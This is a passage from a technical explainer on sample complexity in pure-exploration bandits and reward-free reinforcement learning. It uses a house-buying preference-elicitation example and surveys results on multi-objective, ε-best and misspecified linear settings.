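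With three houses, the XY design split the questions between the garden and the garage. Adding the fourth house changes it to an equal three-way split, because houses 2 and 4 differ in all three attributes and the variance of their estimated difference is 1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + 1/λ₃ per question. This split also estimates every entry of θ equally well. A learner that doesn't yet know which houses are close therefore has to start by learning about all three attributes. It can still save questions later by adapting, because the equal split has a complexity of 1,200, compared with 500 for the best design.

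The same thing happens whenever the options differ in every direction. Suppose a builder offers d optional extras in any combination, and each weight in θ is an extra's value to the buyer minus its price. The best house includes exactly the extras with positive weights, so the agent has to learn the sign of every weight. The complexity is the sum of 1/θᵢ² over the extras. (Houses that differ in several extras are no harder to compare, because the gaps add up at least as fast as the standard errors.) If every weight has the same size w, the complexity is d/w², and the best design asks about each extra equally often. By the time the agent finds the best house, it has also estimated every weight to within about w, so aiming only for the best house saves almost no questions. If a few weights are close to zero and the rest are large, the agent can still save many questions by asking mostly about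 the small ones.

### One choice or many

An agent that will make many choices for the same person may eventually need to know most of θ. Suppose there are twenty attributes, and the agent can ask about one at a time. Each choice depends on two attributes picked at random, and the gap between the options is 0.2, as it is between houses 1 and 2. At δ = 0.05, a single choice takes at least 530 questions, or 265 about each attribute. Learning all twenty attributes equally well takes 5,300 questions.

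| Choices | New questions for every choice | Keeping earlier answers (average) | Learning everything first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | 530 | 5,300 |
| 5 | 2,650 | 2,170 | 5,300 |
| 10 | 5,300 | 3,450 | 5,300 |
| 20 | 10,600 | 4,660 | 5,300 |

An agent that starts afresh each time does worse than the thorough agent after ten choices. In general, the break-even point is the cost of the thorough estimate divided by the cost of a typical choice. An agent that keeps its answers never reaches that point in this example, because it asks about each attribute at most once, when a choice first depends on it. (The table allows a 5% error probability for each choice. If one 5% allowance has to cover twenty choices, every attribute needs slightly more than twice as many answers.)

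This suggests that an agent that can return to the person with more questions should ask only what the current choice requires and keep the answers. It should learn θ thoroughly in advance if it expects more choices than the break-even number and won't be able to ask again, or if each round of questions takes a lot of time or money to set up. A chatbot's reward model, for example, has to judge responses to new prompts without consulting the labelers each time. Zhao and Jun's objection to models that only pick a winner is strongest in such cases.

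### Preparing for any goal

Reinforcement learning researchers have studied a similar trade-off in detail, but with the unknowns swapped. The agent in the houses example knows the options' features and has to learn θ. In *reward-free exploration*, the agent will receive θ later and first has to learn the dynamics, so that it can work out how often any policy visits each state and action. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced this setting, partly because developers often adjust a reward by trial and error and would otherwise have to collect new data after each change. Their method works as follows:

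1. For each state and each step of the process, pretend that the only reward is for being in that state at that step, and use a standard learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. Run policies drawn at random from this collection, and record what happens.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities from the record.
4. When a real reward arrives, compute a good policy for it using these estimates, without collecting more data.

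The agent can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they hardly affect any policy's value. With S states and A actions, the method needs on the order of S²A/ε² runs to get within ε of the best policy for every possible reward, leaving out logarithms and powers of the number of steps. For one reward known in advance, SA/ε² runs are enough. Jin and colleagues also proved that the extra factor of S is unavoidable in the worst case. Roughly speaking, it arises because an agent that must be ready for any reward has to learn the probabilities of all S possible next states after each action, while an agent with a known reward only has to learn one number, the average value of the next state.

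Preparing for a limited set of goals takes much less exploration than preparing for every possible goal. Zhang, Ma and Singla (2020), in *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the exploration needed to serve N tasks grows only with log N if it is done in one shared round, whereas exploring separately for each task multiplies it by N. Their agent acts as if all rewards were zero and seeks out states and actions it has rarely tried.

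Sometimes the agent knows the objectives but not how much weight each will get. *Accommodating Picky Customers* (Wu, Braverman and Yang, 2020) gives the example of a self-driving car whose makers can't know whether a future passenger will prefer a steady ride or fast acceleration. The agent then needs more than the best policy for each objective alone. Suppose one driving style scores 1 for comfort and 0 for speed, another scores 0 and 1, and a third scores 0.6 on both. The third style is best for a passenger who cares equally about the two, but an agent that prepared only for passengers who care about one objective would never choose it.

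With m objectives and S states, Wu and colleagues' method needs min(m, S) times as many samples as learning with a single known reward. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) reduced this factor to min(S, 1 + ln m) for an agent that can query a simulator about any state and action, and proved that no method can improve on it by more than other logarithmic factors. With ten objectives and at least ten states, the factor falls from 10 to 3.3.

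| What the agent must be ready for | Extra factor in the worst case |
|---|---|
| One known reward | 1 |
| Any of N tasks | log N |
| Any weighting of m known objectives, with a simulator | min(S, 1 + ln m) |
| Any reward at all | S |
| Any reward, if rewards and dynamics are linear in d known features | 1 |

The table leaves out constants, other logarithms and powers of the number of steps. Its last row comes from Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022). *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* gives a method that prepares for every reward with on the order of d²/ε² runs, and proves that even a single known reward can require that many.

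Knowing the goal can still help in linear problems, because all these rates describe the hardest environments. In the delivery example, comparing two rules was thousands of times easier than valuing each of them. Similarly, in linear bandits, Soare and colleagues point out that the G-optimal design, which estimates every option's value, is already as good as possible in the worst case, but the XY design can be better by an arbitrarily large factor on particular problems. Knowing the goal therefore helps most when the goal depends on only a small part of the environment.

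The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes reward-free exploration as upfront work that an agent can use for many tasks. The same reasoning probably applies to an agent that learns about people. If it can list, even roughly, the kinds of choices it will face, it should prepare for those instead of trying to learn all of θ.

### Paying for near-ties

In the four-house example, 80% of the questions serve to distinguish two houses that differ by 0.05 points. An agent that settled the garden and the garage, then tossed a coin between houses 1 and 4, would lose 0.025 points on average. Avoiding that loss takes at least 2,120 questions. Halving the gap would quadruple the number of questions and halve what the buyer gains from them, so each question would be worth an eighth as much.

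Accepting any house within ε of the best avoids most of this effort. With ε = 0.1, the agent only has to show that house 4 is at most 0.1 points better than house 1, so its margin of error on the difference can be 0.15 instead of 0.05. The complexity falls from 500 to 89, and the minimum number of questions falls from 2,650 to roughly 470. The agent still has to ask some questions about rooms, because it doesn't yet know that the buyer hardly cares about them.

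Narang and colleagues build the tolerance into their complexity measure for policies by replacing every gap smaller than ε with ε. This limits how much any near-tie can add, and the measure comes to 200 for the four houses. The simplification is cautious, but its result is never more than four times the figure from the calculation above.

Even a small tolerance can lead to a large total loss if the same near-tie keeps coming up. If an agent books a hundred trips for someone and gets the same minor preference wrong each time, the losses add up, even though the person would have needed to answer the relevant questions only once. The tolerance should therefore depend on how many later choices the answer will affect and how much the person minds being asked.

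Sometimes a person wants to know all the good options, not just one. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of drug discovery, where a compound that tests slightly worse than the best may later turn out to have fewer side effects or be easier to make. A house buyer might want a backup in case the first purchase falls through.

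When the agent has to list every acceptable option, the tolerance doesn't make the problem easier, because the agent must decide whether each option is inside or outside the limit. With ε = 0.1, houses within 0.1 points of the best belong on the list. House 4 is inside the limit by 0.05 and house 2 is outside it by 0.1. The complexity of finding the whole list is 800, compared with 500 for finding the single best house and 89 for finding any acceptable one. The extra effort is worthwhile only if the first choice has a real chance of failing.

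### Changing tastes and wrong models

People's preferences can change while the agent is still asking. If it drops an attribute after a few early answers, it won't notice that the person has started to care about it. Xiong, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *A/B Testing and Best-arm Identification for Linear Bandits*, study this problem for websites, whose visitors change from hour to hour. They look for the option with the highest average value over the whole test. Their simplest method draws every query at random from the G-optimal design and never adapts, so it keeps collecting information about every feature throughout the test. The probability of error with K options, d features and T queries is at most

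K · exp(−T·Δmin² / (12d)),

however θ changes, where Δmin is the smallest gap in average value. With ten features, 10,000 options and a gap of 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, about 5,900 queries bring this below 5%. When θ is stable, an adaptive design can need far fewer. Xiong and colleagues therefore also propose a method that favors the most useful queries but keeps some randomness. In their experiments, it never did worse than the G-optimal design and compared well with the best methods for a stable θ. Neither method can predict what the person will want next month, so an agent with long-term responsibilities should occasionally repeat old questions.

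The linear model may also be wrong, or the agent may not know which features it needs. *Near Instance Optimal Model Selection for Pure Exploration Linear Bandits* (Zhu, Katz-Samuels and Nowak, 2021) and *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) study transductive identification when only the first few features on a list matter, but the learner doesn't know how many. Their method starts recommending the best option after nearly as few queries as if the learner had known the number. But the learner can't tell when this has happened, because a feature it hasn't checked might make another option better, so a guarantee requires checking them all. If the linear formula is wrong by up to γ for each option, a learner can generally expect to find only an option within about √d·γ of the best. Doing better can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with d, even without noise. *Dealing With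 Misspecification In Fixed-Confidence Linear Top-m Identification* (Réda, Tirinzoni and Degenne, 2021) proves that unless a learner knows a limit on γ in advance, it gains nothing from the linear formula and needs as many queries as if the options were unrelated. A narrow design makes it hard to judge what that limit should be. In the three-house example, the agent estimates two weights from two kinds of question, so the weights fit the average answers perfectly, even if a garden is worth much less to the buyer as part of a five-room house than when the agent asks about it alone. The best design includes no questions about whole houses, which are the only ones that could reveal this.
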